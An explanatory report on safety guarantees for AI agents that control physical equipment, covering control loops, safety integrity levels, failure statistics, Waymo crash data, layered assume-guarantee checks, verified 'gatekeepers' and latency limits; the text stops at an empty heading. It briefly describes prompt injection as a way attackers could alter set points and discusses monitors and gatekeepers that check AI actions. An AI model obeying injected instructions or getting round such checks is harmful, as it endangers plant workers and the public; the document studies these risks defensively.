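# Safety guarantees for AI agents that control physical systems

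## What changes when an AI agent controls physical equipment?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal, often over many steps. Most agents work on documents, code and web pages, but some now connect to operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment in factories, refineries, railways and power grids. Such an agent becomes part of a cyber-physical system, in which computers sense and act on a physical process through a feedback loop. Engineers have spent decades learning to keep these loops safe, mostly with controllers that respond within a fixed time and give the same output for the same input. A large language model (LLM), the type of model behind most current agents, usually does neither. How much that matters depends on the agent's role in the loop and what it can command.

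### The feedback loop

In a typical factory steam boiler, a burner boils the water and a pump replaces what leaves as steam. If the water level drops too low, the metal tubes overheat and can burst, and if it rises too high, water gets into the steam pipes. A sensor measures the level, and a controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, to calculate how far to open the feedwater valve. The valve is the actuator, the part that changes something in the physical world. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes control loops in the same terms.

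The inner loop is a fast conventional controller that keeps a physical variable near its target. A slower supervisory controller above it sets its targets, limits or operating mode. In a boiler house, the supervisory controller might raise the steam pressure target before the morning shift or decide which of three boilers should run. Loops can nest, so that one loop's result sets another's target. NIST gives loop cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

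Many hazardous processes also have a safety instrumented system, an independent system that brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. A safe state is a condition in which the equipment can remain without causing harm. On the boiler, this system would be a low-water trip, a separate sensor that shuts off the burner when the water is too low, whatever the ordinary controller is doing. Independence matters because if an AI agent can raise the steam target but cannot access the trip, the trip will still work when the agent makes a bad decision.

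### Where AI sits in an industrial network

Engineers usually describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which divides it into levels, from the devices that touch the physical process to the company's ordinary business computers. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance that nine security agencies from seven countries published in December 2025, gives examples of AI at each level.

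| Purdue level | What sits there | Example uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models or spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers) and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Control systems for one process or line, and the operators' screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
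| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems and historians (databases of past measurements) | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Ordinary company IT | Agents and language models that improve workflows; analysis of plant data alongside business data |

The guidance places predictive models, which estimate a quantity or a category from data, mainly at levels 0 to 3. It typically places language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice, but the agencies also firmly advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

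An agent's role matters as well as its level, because the levels show where software runs and are a poor guide to what equipment it can affect. For example, a language model on a business server at level 4 that has permission to write the boiler's pressure target acts on the burner at level 0 through the systems in between.

### Four roles for an agent

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys research on language models in control systems and sorts it by how tightly the model is coupled to the fast control loop.

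In the loosest coupling, the agent acts as an interpreter. It turns operators' notes, logs or a plain-language goal into a formal estimate or objective that the controller can use. In the boiler house, it might read the shift log and record that one feedwater pump is under repair.

A supervisor changes the settings of the inner loop while the system runs. In simplified form, Du and Chan write the arrangement as

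u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(tₖ)),

where x is the state of the equipment, u the command to the actuator, κ the inner loop's control law, and θ the settings that the language model chose at its latest call, at time tₖ. The controller recalculates u from fresh measurements the whole time. θ stays frozen until the next call, and if that call fails the old θ remains in force. The boiler therefore always has a working level controller, even if its target is stale or foolish.

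A planner breaks a job into steps or coordinates several machines: the start-up sequence for a cold boiler, say. SayCan, a robot system that Du and Chan use as an example, has a language model propose skills and a second learned model screen out those the robot is unlikely to manage. (Feasible and safe are different things, of course. A robot may be perfectly able to knock over a beaker.)

Finally, an agent can act as a policy that issues commands directly. It replaces κ, and its output positions the valve. Du and Chan argue that guarantees weaken as coupling tightens, and they find essentially no formal guarantees for RT-2, a robot model that acts in this role. They put LLM4PLC at the other extreme. It uses a language model to write controller code offline and conventional tools to verify the code before it reaches the plant.

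Real systems differ in which of these roles they give the agent. Du and Chan report that research on automated driving consistently places the language model above a low-level controller. As a supervisor, the model might choose a lower target speed near roadworks while the controller handles steering and braking. In LanguageMPC, a driving framework they cite, the language model adjusts the controller's parameters.

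So far, AI in infrastructure is mostly coupled more loosely to physical equipment. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that electric utilities use AI to rank maintenance work and forecast demand, which is close to the interpreter's role. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This would be a much more serious problem if the system issued switching commands than it is for forecasts. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools that go further, to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, but this funding does not mean the tools are already running a grid.

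At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a purification tower about every 15 minutes. An AI model now makes those adjustments, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The model learned by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error against a score. It is a specialised controller rather than a language model, a difference that matters when reading claims about "AI agents" in industry because the term covers both.

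### Why a plant is unlike an office

When an AI agent controls physical equipment, its actions often have to be checked before it takes them, because some mistakes, such as bursting a boiler tube or releasing a gas, can't be undone. Reviewing the agent's work afterwards is reasonable for a spreadsheet, since the user can restore an earlier version of the file.

Unlike a document, a physical process also keeps changing while the agent thinks. Suppose the feedwater pump fails and the boiler's water level starts to fall by one centimetre every two seconds. If a language model takes 20 seconds to answer, the level will have dropped 10 centimetres by then, and an answer that was right for the earlier level may now be wrong. How long a delay is tolerable depends on the process and the agent's role.

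Closing a chatbot when in doubt does little harm, but stopping physical equipment may not be safe. Cutting the burner is probably safe for the boiler itself, but it may not be for the equipment that depends on its steam. At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, dips in steam pressure can trip compressors, which leads to plant shutdowns and to flaring, the burning of gas that the plant can no longer process. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) lists these among the problems that led the refinery to try AI.

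Slowing or stopping a machine on a production line differs from predicting its breakdown because the action can affect other parts of production, according to the Swedish research institute RISE in Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*. In an example from NIST, a failed communications link deprives a power grid's control system of monitoring and control. A large generating unit goes offline as a result, the imbalance spreads, and the blackout reaches refineries and water treatment works. On a smaller scale, a car that brakes to a halt in the fast lane can endanger the traffic behind it. Designers have to work out a safe state for each system, and sometimes for each phase of its operation, which may mean continuing to run at reduced output.

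In CISA's guidance, safety means whether the equipment can physically harm people or property, and security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. A boiler with a worn-out valve can be secure but unsafe, while a thief who copies its operating records breaches its security without making it more dangerous. An attacker who changes a set point breaches security and can also make the equipment unsafe. A language model gives attackers another way to do this, called prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in text that the model will read.

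Robustness is the ability to stay within safe limits despite bounded errors, disturbances or unfamiliar inputs. Resilience is the ability to keep or regain safety and essential functions after a failure or disruption. If the boiler's level sensor reads two centimetres high and the water still stays within limits, the loop is robust to that error. If the sensor fails and the controller switches to a spare, or an operator takes over by hand, the system is resilient. A system can be strong in one and weak in the other. For example, an agent may cope well with noisy readings, but operators who rely on it may forget how to run the plant without it.

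### What is running in late 2026

AI agents in factories mostly coordinate the work around machines, such as routing a repair order or checking whether a spare part is in stock, according to the trade publication TechTarget, although vendors' announcements can suggest that agents already run factories. For safety, the main question about any deployment is who issues the command. An advisory system informs a person, who decides what to do. With approved actions, the agent prepares a specific command and a person releases it. Under autonomous control, the agent sends the command to the equipment without a person in between.

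AI systems that advise operators are the easiest kind to find. The Port Arthur refinery began its pilot with Honeywell in October 2024, on a unit that uses heat to crack heavy oil into lighter products. Thomas Klein, a process control engineer there, told a Honeywell user conference that the models predicted dips in steam pressure 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before. Operators had acted on at least two of the alerts, which is encouraging but too little to judge a warning system by, especially since Control Global's account gives no false alarm rate. Another model predicted with 75% accuracy when the unit's drums would need switching, but the refinery dropped it because switching also depended on conditions outside the model's scope. Klein reported this failure at the vendor's own event, which makes his account somewhat more trustworthy than a press release.

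Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, has models in live operation at Marl and Antwerp that recommend operating conditions within seconds. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by 6% on average after the company introduced a dashboard based on the models in late 2024. This is a before-and-after comparison by the company's own researchers, so other changes at the plant could explain part of the saving. Operators review each recommendation before they adjust anything. Evonik is also developing automatic transfer of the results to its control systems, and if that removes the review, the models will control the process autonomously instead of advising operators. Emerson's new agents are further removed from physical equipment. Canadian Mining Journal's *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering,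 production software* describes tools for process simulation and production planning.

Less has been published about AI agents whose actions a person must approve first. The clearest case is a stage in the ENEOS project at Yokkaichi. For six months, operators reviewed the model's proposed settings and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. In October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced that they would develop agents to "recommend or initiate corrective actions", in the words of Chemical Processing, with personnel keeping control of critical decisions. These agents are still only planned, and the description covers both agents that give advice and agents that act on their own.

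ENEOS has the longest record of autonomous control among these cases. After the six months of review, the model ran the tower for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. ENEOS says the model has since run in routine production for more than four years without model-related problems, and that the tower uses about 40% less steam than under manual control. Yokogawa, which developed the system with ENEOS, sponsored Control Global's coverage, so these are the claims of interested parties. Fixed rules also limited what the model could do, the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on dangerous actions) stayed active, and operators could switch the model off. The published account does not report how often any of these safeguards was needed, so it is hard to tell how much of the clean record is due to the model.

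Yokogawa (2025) also announced that several reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company first trained them on a simulator, then connected them to the existing control system to use its safety functions. It reported early reductions of 10% to 15% in the use of steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. Neither site is evidence that a language model can safely do the same job.

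*Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing* (Edwards, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports on 33 interviews across 28 companies, most of which were not deploying fully autonomous agents. Typically, an agent had a narrow task and a person validated its output. Interviewees attributed this more to scattered data, security rules and old software than to weak models. The sample was small and non-random, and much of the work was engineering design rather than control of physical equipment.

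TechTarget supports its caution with a 2026 qualitative study of industrial adoption that it does not name. The study is very probably *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), because the barriers TechTarget lists match those in the paper. The paper draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies and grades each company's most advanced production use from 0 to 5. Seven companies had reached level 1 (AI assistants), four were at level 2 (agents with bounded tasks), and one was at level 3 (several agents sharing work under human direction). But the study covers software engineering inside industrial firms and has no figures on agents that run physical equipment, so TechTarget stretches it a little by using it to describe factory operations.

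One of its cases does carry over. A company under safety regulation had built an experimental set of agents that broke down malfunction scenarios, rated their severity and drafted a table of requirements, with a person in charge of the final evaluation. Safety-related use required documented limits on the system's behaviour, and Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues report that a system whose output could vary from run to run could not meet this requirement.

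## What counts as a safety guarantee, and how strong must it be?

A safety guarantee is a claim that a system will stay within stated limits, together with the conditions under which the claim holds and the grounds for believing it. For example, an engineer can state which failures would burst a boiler, how often to expect them, and what evidence supports that estimate, but cannot promise that the boiler will never burst. Guarantees vary greatly in strength, and a good way to tell them apart is to ask what observation would prove each one false.

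### Four kinds of guarantee

A proof under stated assumptions covers every case those assumptions allow. Suppose the water in a boiler never falls faster than half a centimetre per second, and the low-water trip always shuts off the burner within 10 seconds. The level can then fall at most 5 centimetres before the burner is off, so a trip that acts 10 centimetres above the tubes will always act in time. This holds whatever an AI agent does, as long as the agent can't affect either assumption. But a burst pipe can make the first assumption false. If the boiler drains at 2 centimetres per second, the level falls 20 centimetres in those 10 seconds and uncovers the tubes while the burner is still lit. The proof's logic is still correct, but the proof no longer applies to this boiler. A reviewer can therefore challenge a proof by looking for an error in the logic, which software can check, or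 for a false assumption, which someone has to check against the equipment.

A bound on the probability of failure allows for some failures. An engineer might calculate from the failure rates of the sensor, relay and fuel valve that the trip will fail at most 1% of the times the water gets too low. One failure wouldn't refute this, but two failures in 20 tests would be strong evidence against it, because a trip that fails 1% of the time would fail at least twice in fewer than 2% of such test series.

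Engineers can gather statistical evidence by counting a system's failures over many hours or miles of operation and working out how high the true failure rate could be. This method is attractive for language models because it doesn't require understanding how the system works, and nobody can yet analyse a language model's inner workings the way an engineer analyses a relay. Later failures at a higher rate would refute the estimate. A software update or a new raw material can also make the estimate irrelevant, even if nothing fails, because the record describes the old system in the old conditions.

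The argument from independent layers is that several protections would have to fail together before anyone gets hurt. If two trips each fail on 1% of demands, and their failures are unrelated, both fail on one demand in 10,000. But if one failure in ten has a shared cause, such as a technician miscalibrating both sensors on the same afternoon, both trips fail together on about one demand in 1,000, ten times as often. Reviewers can therefore challenge the argument by finding a shared cause, such as an AI agent with permission to change the settings of both trips.

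### Safety integrity levels

How strong a guarantee has to be depends on how bad an accident would be and how often the equipment comes close to one. Engineers express the required strength as a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 defined in the international standard IEC 61508. The level applies to one safety function, such as "shut off the burner when the water is low", not to a whole plant or the company that runs it.

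| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each band includes its lower figure and excludes its upper one. The low-demand column is for functions that are needed at most once a year, which is typical of emergency trips. The other column is for functions that are needed more often or all the time, such as a car's brakes.

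To choose a level, the owner first decides how often an accident would be tolerable. Suppose the owner would tolerate overheated boiler tubes once in 1,000 years, and that without a trip the water would get dangerously low once in ten years. The trip must then stop 99 of every 100 such events, so its probability of failure on demand can be at most 0.01, the strictest value in the SIL 1 band. In practice, people argue mostly about the two inputs, the tolerable accident rate and the expected rate of low-water events.

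IEC 61508 also sets requirements for how a company designs, writes and tests the safety function. Engineers can measure how quickly valves wear out, but a software fault is present from the start and produces the same wrong result whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. A language model therefore doesn't qualify for SIL 1 just by answering 99 of 100 test questions correctly.

### How an agent can weaken a trip without touching it

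The level in this example depends on the water getting too low once in ten years. For a low-demand function, the frequency of hazardous events is approximately

hazardous events per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand.

With one demand in ten years and a failure probability of 0.01, the rate of hazardous events is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, which is the owner's target. Suppose an AI agent takes over the steam pressure target and changes it more often and more sharply to follow fuel prices. The water level swings with each change, so the trip has to act once a year instead of once in ten years. The rate rises to 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 hazardous events a year, or one in 100 years.

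The boiler is now ten times more dangerous, even though the trip is unchanged and would still pass every test it passed before. To meet the target again, the owner would need either a trip with a failure probability of 0.001, which means upgrading to SIL 2, or an agent that stays further from the limit. For the same reason, we can't tell without the missing count of interlock activations at the ENEOS plant whether the model made the tower safer or relied more on its interlocks.

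The formula overestimates the accident rate when demands are frequent. A trip that fails on 1% of demands is usually out of order 1% of the time without anyone knowing. If hidden faults arise at a rate of 0.02 a year and technicians test the trip once a year, a fault stays hidden for half a year on average, and 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. With one demand a month, the formula gives 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 accidents a year. But the true rate can't exceed 0.02 a year, because the trip breaks only that often and each fault causes at most one accident before someone repairs it.

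The error grows gradually. With yearly tests and one demand a year, the simple formula overstates the risk by about a third, and IEC 61508 sets its limit at that demand rate. Above it, engineers use the trip's own rate of dangerous failures, here 0.02 a year or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is SIL 1 in the right-hand column. That is lower than the formula's 0.12 but still 20 times the owner's target. With monthly demands, the yearly test also loses most of its value, because a demand will usually reveal the fault first. A fuel valve that slams shut every month may also wear out sooner.

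### What a clean record can show

Companies often support a safety claim by saying that nothing has gone wrong so far. The strength of that evidence follows from a short calculation. If failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). A high rate would make a clean record surprising, so one can ask which rate would leave only a 5% chance of it:

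e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, n hours of operation without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing a rate below one failure per million hours therefore takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years of operation for one unit. A single failure in that time raises the requirement to about 541 years. One failure per million hours is only the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2 for a function that works continuously. The border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 is a rate ten times lower, which takes ten times as many hours to show.

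The ENEOS model ran for 35 days in a trial without a manual takeover, which rules out, at 95% confidence, a true rate above about one takeover every 12 days. The company also reports four years of routine production without model-related problems, which, if accurate, rules out more than about one problem every 16 months at the same confidence. These records are good evidence that the model works in routine operation, but they provide very little evidence about an accident that should happen less than once in 1,000 years.

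In principle, 342 identical units could collect the hours in a single year, but only if they are alike and fail independently. These assumptions are hard to meet with language models. When the provider updates the model, the owner is no longer running the system that built up the earlier record. An attacker who uses prompt injection searches for an input that makes the agent fail rather than drawing inputs at random, so years of ordinary inputs are a poor guide to what the attacker will find.

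### The record of robotaxis

Road vehicles come closest to meeting the rule's requirements, because a company can run thousands of similar cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

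Ten years later, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has nearly covered the first of these distances. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But under the 2016 calculation, that distance is enough only if nobody dies. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes two fatal crashes that involved a Waymo car in that period, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in either, but the calculation includes deaths regardless of fault. With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison of fatalities.

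Injuries are more common than deaths, so the data say much more about them.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo takes the crash data for its own cars from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. It derives the human crash rate for comparison from police records and traffic volumes in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles on both sides because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes instead for human drivers would make them look almost twice as safe as they are.

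The company also raises the injury crash figure for human drivers, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows are not corrected this way, so if anything they make human drivers look safer than they are.

Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries in either Los Angeles or Atlanta, a 100% reduction in both cities. The Los Angeles result is based on 67 million miles, so by the rule of three the true rate is very probably below 0.045 per million miles, less than a third of the human benchmark of 0.15. The Atlanta result is based on 8.6 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.35, well above the benchmark of 0.22. The Atlanta data alone therefore can't show that Waymo is even as safe as human drivers.

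Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by motor insurers, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Its researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a person to report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 of these involved a Waymo car in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers between 2021 and 2024, according to Smart Cities Dive. The IIHS figure includes crashes without injuries, which may partly explain why the reduction is smaller than Waymo's. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the cars are safer "on a limited scale", and the institute calls for better federal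 monitoring.

Waymo's cars have driven mostly on surface streets in cities with little or no snow. Their safety record applies only within their operating domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed and claimed to be safe. Waymo's benchmark doesn't correct for time of day, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it compares the cars with human drivers overall rather than with sober, attentive ones. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems crash less often than people, but that nobody can yet say this of the industry as a whole.

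Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software. For a new version, the company relies on a safety case, and later checks it against the crash record. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Factories need such an argument even more, because they seldom have a fleet to learn from.

### Contracts between layers

When testing would take more miles than any fleet can drive, engineers can divide the problem into parts and guarantee each one separately. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about the rest of the system. The boiler's inner loop might guarantee a safe water level on the assumption that the steam target never changes by more than a set amount per minute. Whatever sets the target must guarantee that limit. If the guarantees satisfy all the assumptions, the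 components are compatible, and engineers can replace one with another that meets the same contract without analysing the whole boiler again.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply this idea to agents built on language models. Their example is a care robot with instructions to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed, and leave residents in peace during rest periods. Three layers check its work, each as soon as the necessary information exists:

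- The user layer checks the plan before the robot moves. It rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours or takes active cameras through a bathroom.
- The operational layer checks the plan against what the sensors show. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor.
- The functional layer checks the movement itself. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and uses a safety filter, which changes or blocks dangerous commands, to limit the force of the arm.

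The user layer guarantees a permitted plan, which the operational layer assumes. The operational layer guarantees suitable conditions and a speed limit, which the functional layer assumes. Reports also travel upwards, so the robot can make a new plan if someone has moved the furniture in Room 18.

Each guarantee holds only with some probability. For illustration, Bensalem and colleagues use 0.95 for the user layer, 0.90 for the operational layer and 0.92 for the functional layer. The chances of failure are then 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. In the worst case these failures never coincide, so they add up to 0.23, and the probability that all three guarantees hold is at least

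0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77.

This bound does not assume that the layers fail independently. All three layers in the robot's chain have to work because each deals with a different danger, whereas a second boiler trip gives another chance to prevent the same accident. If bad sensors reduce the operational layer to 0.75, the bound drops to 0.62, and improving both other layers to 0.99 raises it only to 0.73.

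The paper presents one of its more optimistic figures, 0.830, as a tighter lower bound, but the formula gives an upper bound, and the paper's own exact result is lower, at 0.826. Another figure, 0.857, comes from estimates of how well each layer does once the earlier ones have succeeded. It exceeds the upper bound, so the illustrative inputs can't all describe the same robot.

No care home would accept a guarantee that allows 23 unsafe rounds in 100, and Bensalem and colleagues don't suggest that one should. They present the bounds as a target for certification. Nobody yet knows how to estimate the probabilities properly, because each step of a language model depends on the steps before it, which violates the assumptions of standard statistical methods. A new model requires new estimates, and if several layers use the same model, one fault can make them all fail. Their position paper contains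 no experiments, and its proof that three layers are the minimum starts by requiring three separate checks, so it will mainly persuade readers who already accept those requirements. The argument does rest on a sound observation, that nobody can check a corridor for people before the robot has looked at it.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Some researchers want stronger guarantees than any of these. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's surroundings behave, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

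A proof is attractive because it covers situations that have never occurred, including those an attacker might look for, as long as the model includes them. It also reduces how much anyone has to trust AI. Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme on the subject, that a certificate can be hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity rather like energy that always decreases as a system moves, which shows that the system will settle down. An AI system can use any method to search for such a function, because a small, trusted program checks the answer.

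Ammann cites an American military research programme in which software components with formal proofs, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on systems that included a crewed helicopter. But these were proofs about code, which is much easier to describe exactly than weather, traffic or a corroded pipe.

Critics object that the model may be wrong, in which case a proof about it does not guarantee that the real system is safe. Bensalem and colleagues similarly argue that noisy sensors, incomplete observations and changing conditions weaken guarantees based on formal models. Model mismatch, the difference between how a simulator and the real system behave, is a familiar problem in engineering. The specification can also be wrong. For example, a rule that cuts the burner to protect the boiler may not account for the compressors that depend on the boiler's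 steam.

Proponents reply that a model can be useful without being complete. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, it needs only as much detail as the specification and the use require, and where feasible it should err on the side of caution by allowing for more than will really happen. In the boiler proof, the engineer could assume that the water may fall as fast as 2 centimetres per second instead of half a centimetre. The proof would then cover the burst pipe, but only if the trip acted at least 20 centimetres above the tubes. Because that is closer to the normal water level, the trip would shut down a healthy boiler more often, and still more cautious assumptions could keep it from running at all.

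Another reply is to check the model during operation. Ammann proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model and report anomalies, and describes systems with a backup controller. This would catch many errors in the model, but only those that the sensors reveal early enough for the system to reach a safe state. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further and proposes agents that learn their world models and correct them during operation. It cites work in which researchers could measure a learned model's error. Measuring the error is better than not knowing it, but the measurement reflects the conditions in which someone collected the data, and those may not include a burst pipe.

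On balance, the replies work well for a boiler, where physics limits how fast anything can change and engineers know most of the ways it can fail. They work less well for a care home or a city street, where the model would have to include people.

The main public test of these ideas has moved away from physical equipment for now. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. In November 2025, ARIA explained that it had stopped a planned phase of machine-learning research because the programme's leaders expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the same abilities soon (ARIA, 2025). Ammann, who now directs the programme,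 writes that £18 million went instead to tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Ammann lists industrial process control, water treatment and energy systems among the possible applications once the tools have matured. The programme ends in late 2027, which leaves little time to try the tools on a working plant.

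## How much delay can a physical process tolerate?

Guarantees about physical equipment usually include a deadline. The boiler proof holds only if the trip shuts off the burner within 10 seconds, and a correct command is useless once the tubes have burst. Latency is the time from a measurement to the physical effect of the action based on it. Because of latency, an action may take effect after the process has crossed its limit, or a series of late corrections may make the process swing further and further from its target.

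### Where the time goes

An agent that supervises a plant needs time for sensing, network transfer, model calls, tool calls (such as looking up a piping diagram), validation and actuation. Model calls can be a small part of the total, though they get most of the attention.

Sensing can take the longest. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested how language-model agents respond to faults in a simulation of a hypothetical chemical plant, in which a reactor feeds a distillation column. To reduce false alarms, the monitoring software confirms a fault only after three abnormal samples in a row. In four trials, confirmation took between 1 minute, for a pressure sensor that read too low, and 8.5 minutes, for a vent valve that gradually lost capacity.

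A local network adds little delay by comparison. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) describes a robot that takes about 10 to 15 milliseconds to exchange data with the server running its model.

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) timed agents that dealt with faults in two other simulated plants, a set of mixing tanks and a cooled reactor. The agents used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. A single model call took 2 to 3 seconds on average, but a complete run took 33 to 41 seconds for the tanks and 43 to 52 seconds for the reactor. For the tanks, the paper attributes the extra time to retrieving plant data, repeating the cycle at each step, simulating and checking proposals, logging, and retrying after a rejection.

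A faster model may save less time than expected. On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini answered more quickly than GPT-4o-mini (2.1 seconds per call against 2.7), but its full runs took longer (51.9 seconds against 43.3). Retries also added little time. When a cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two extra proposals per run, but these runs were only 3 seconds longer than those for a worn pump, where its first proposal always passed. Most of the time seems to be fixed overhead from the surrounding software and simulation. Newer models may be faster, or slower if they reason at length before answering.

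Actuation includes the process's response as well as the valve's movement. If a reactor takes a minute to cool after the cooling valve opens, that minute counts as latency too.

### How much time different processes allow

When a fallen tree short-circuits a high-voltage power line, protective relays and breakers typically have about a tenth of a second (five cycles of alternating current in a 50 Hz grid) to disconnect the line.

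The delay a car can tolerate depends on its speed and its distance from the obstacle. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres every second. Hard braking on a dry road slows it by about 7 metres per second every second, so it needs 55 metres to stop. If a stationary lorry is 100 metres ahead, the car has 45 metres, or 1.6 seconds, in which to detect it and start braking.

For robots that act on camera images, *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) classes 10 updates per second as acceptable and 100 as high performance, because ordinary cameras deliver 24 to 60 images per second. *RoboECC* (2026) sets a higher threshold of more than 30 updates per second. These figures are rules of thumb for smooth control and are not based on an analysis of what the robot might hit. Some inner control loops are faster still, and Du and Chan put their timing requirements below a millisecond.

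Chemical processes usually allow more time, but the amount depends on the fault. In the plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, a failed reflux pump (which returns liquid to the top of the column) causes an automatic shutdown after 6.9 minutes if nobody intervenes. A pressure sensor that reads too low takes more than three hours to cause one. The table below compares these limits with the times that Vyas and colleagues measured.

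| Process | Time available | One model call (2 to 3 s) | Complete agent run (33 to 52 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a high-voltage line | About 0.1 s | Too slow | Too slow |
| Robot arm guided by cameras | 0.01 to 0.1 s per update | Too slow | Too slow |
| Car at 100 km/h, lorry 100 m ahead | 1.6 s | Too slow | Too slow |
| Distillation column, failed reflux pump | 6.9 min | In time | In time if detection is quick |
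| Same plant, faulty pressure sensor | Over 3 hours | In time | In time |

In a separate trial, the monitoring software took 2 minutes to confirm that the reflux pump had failed, which would leave 4.9 minutes for everything else. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the agent and validator worked, so it is still unknown whether an agent would meet this deadline in practice.

### Why the slowest cases matter

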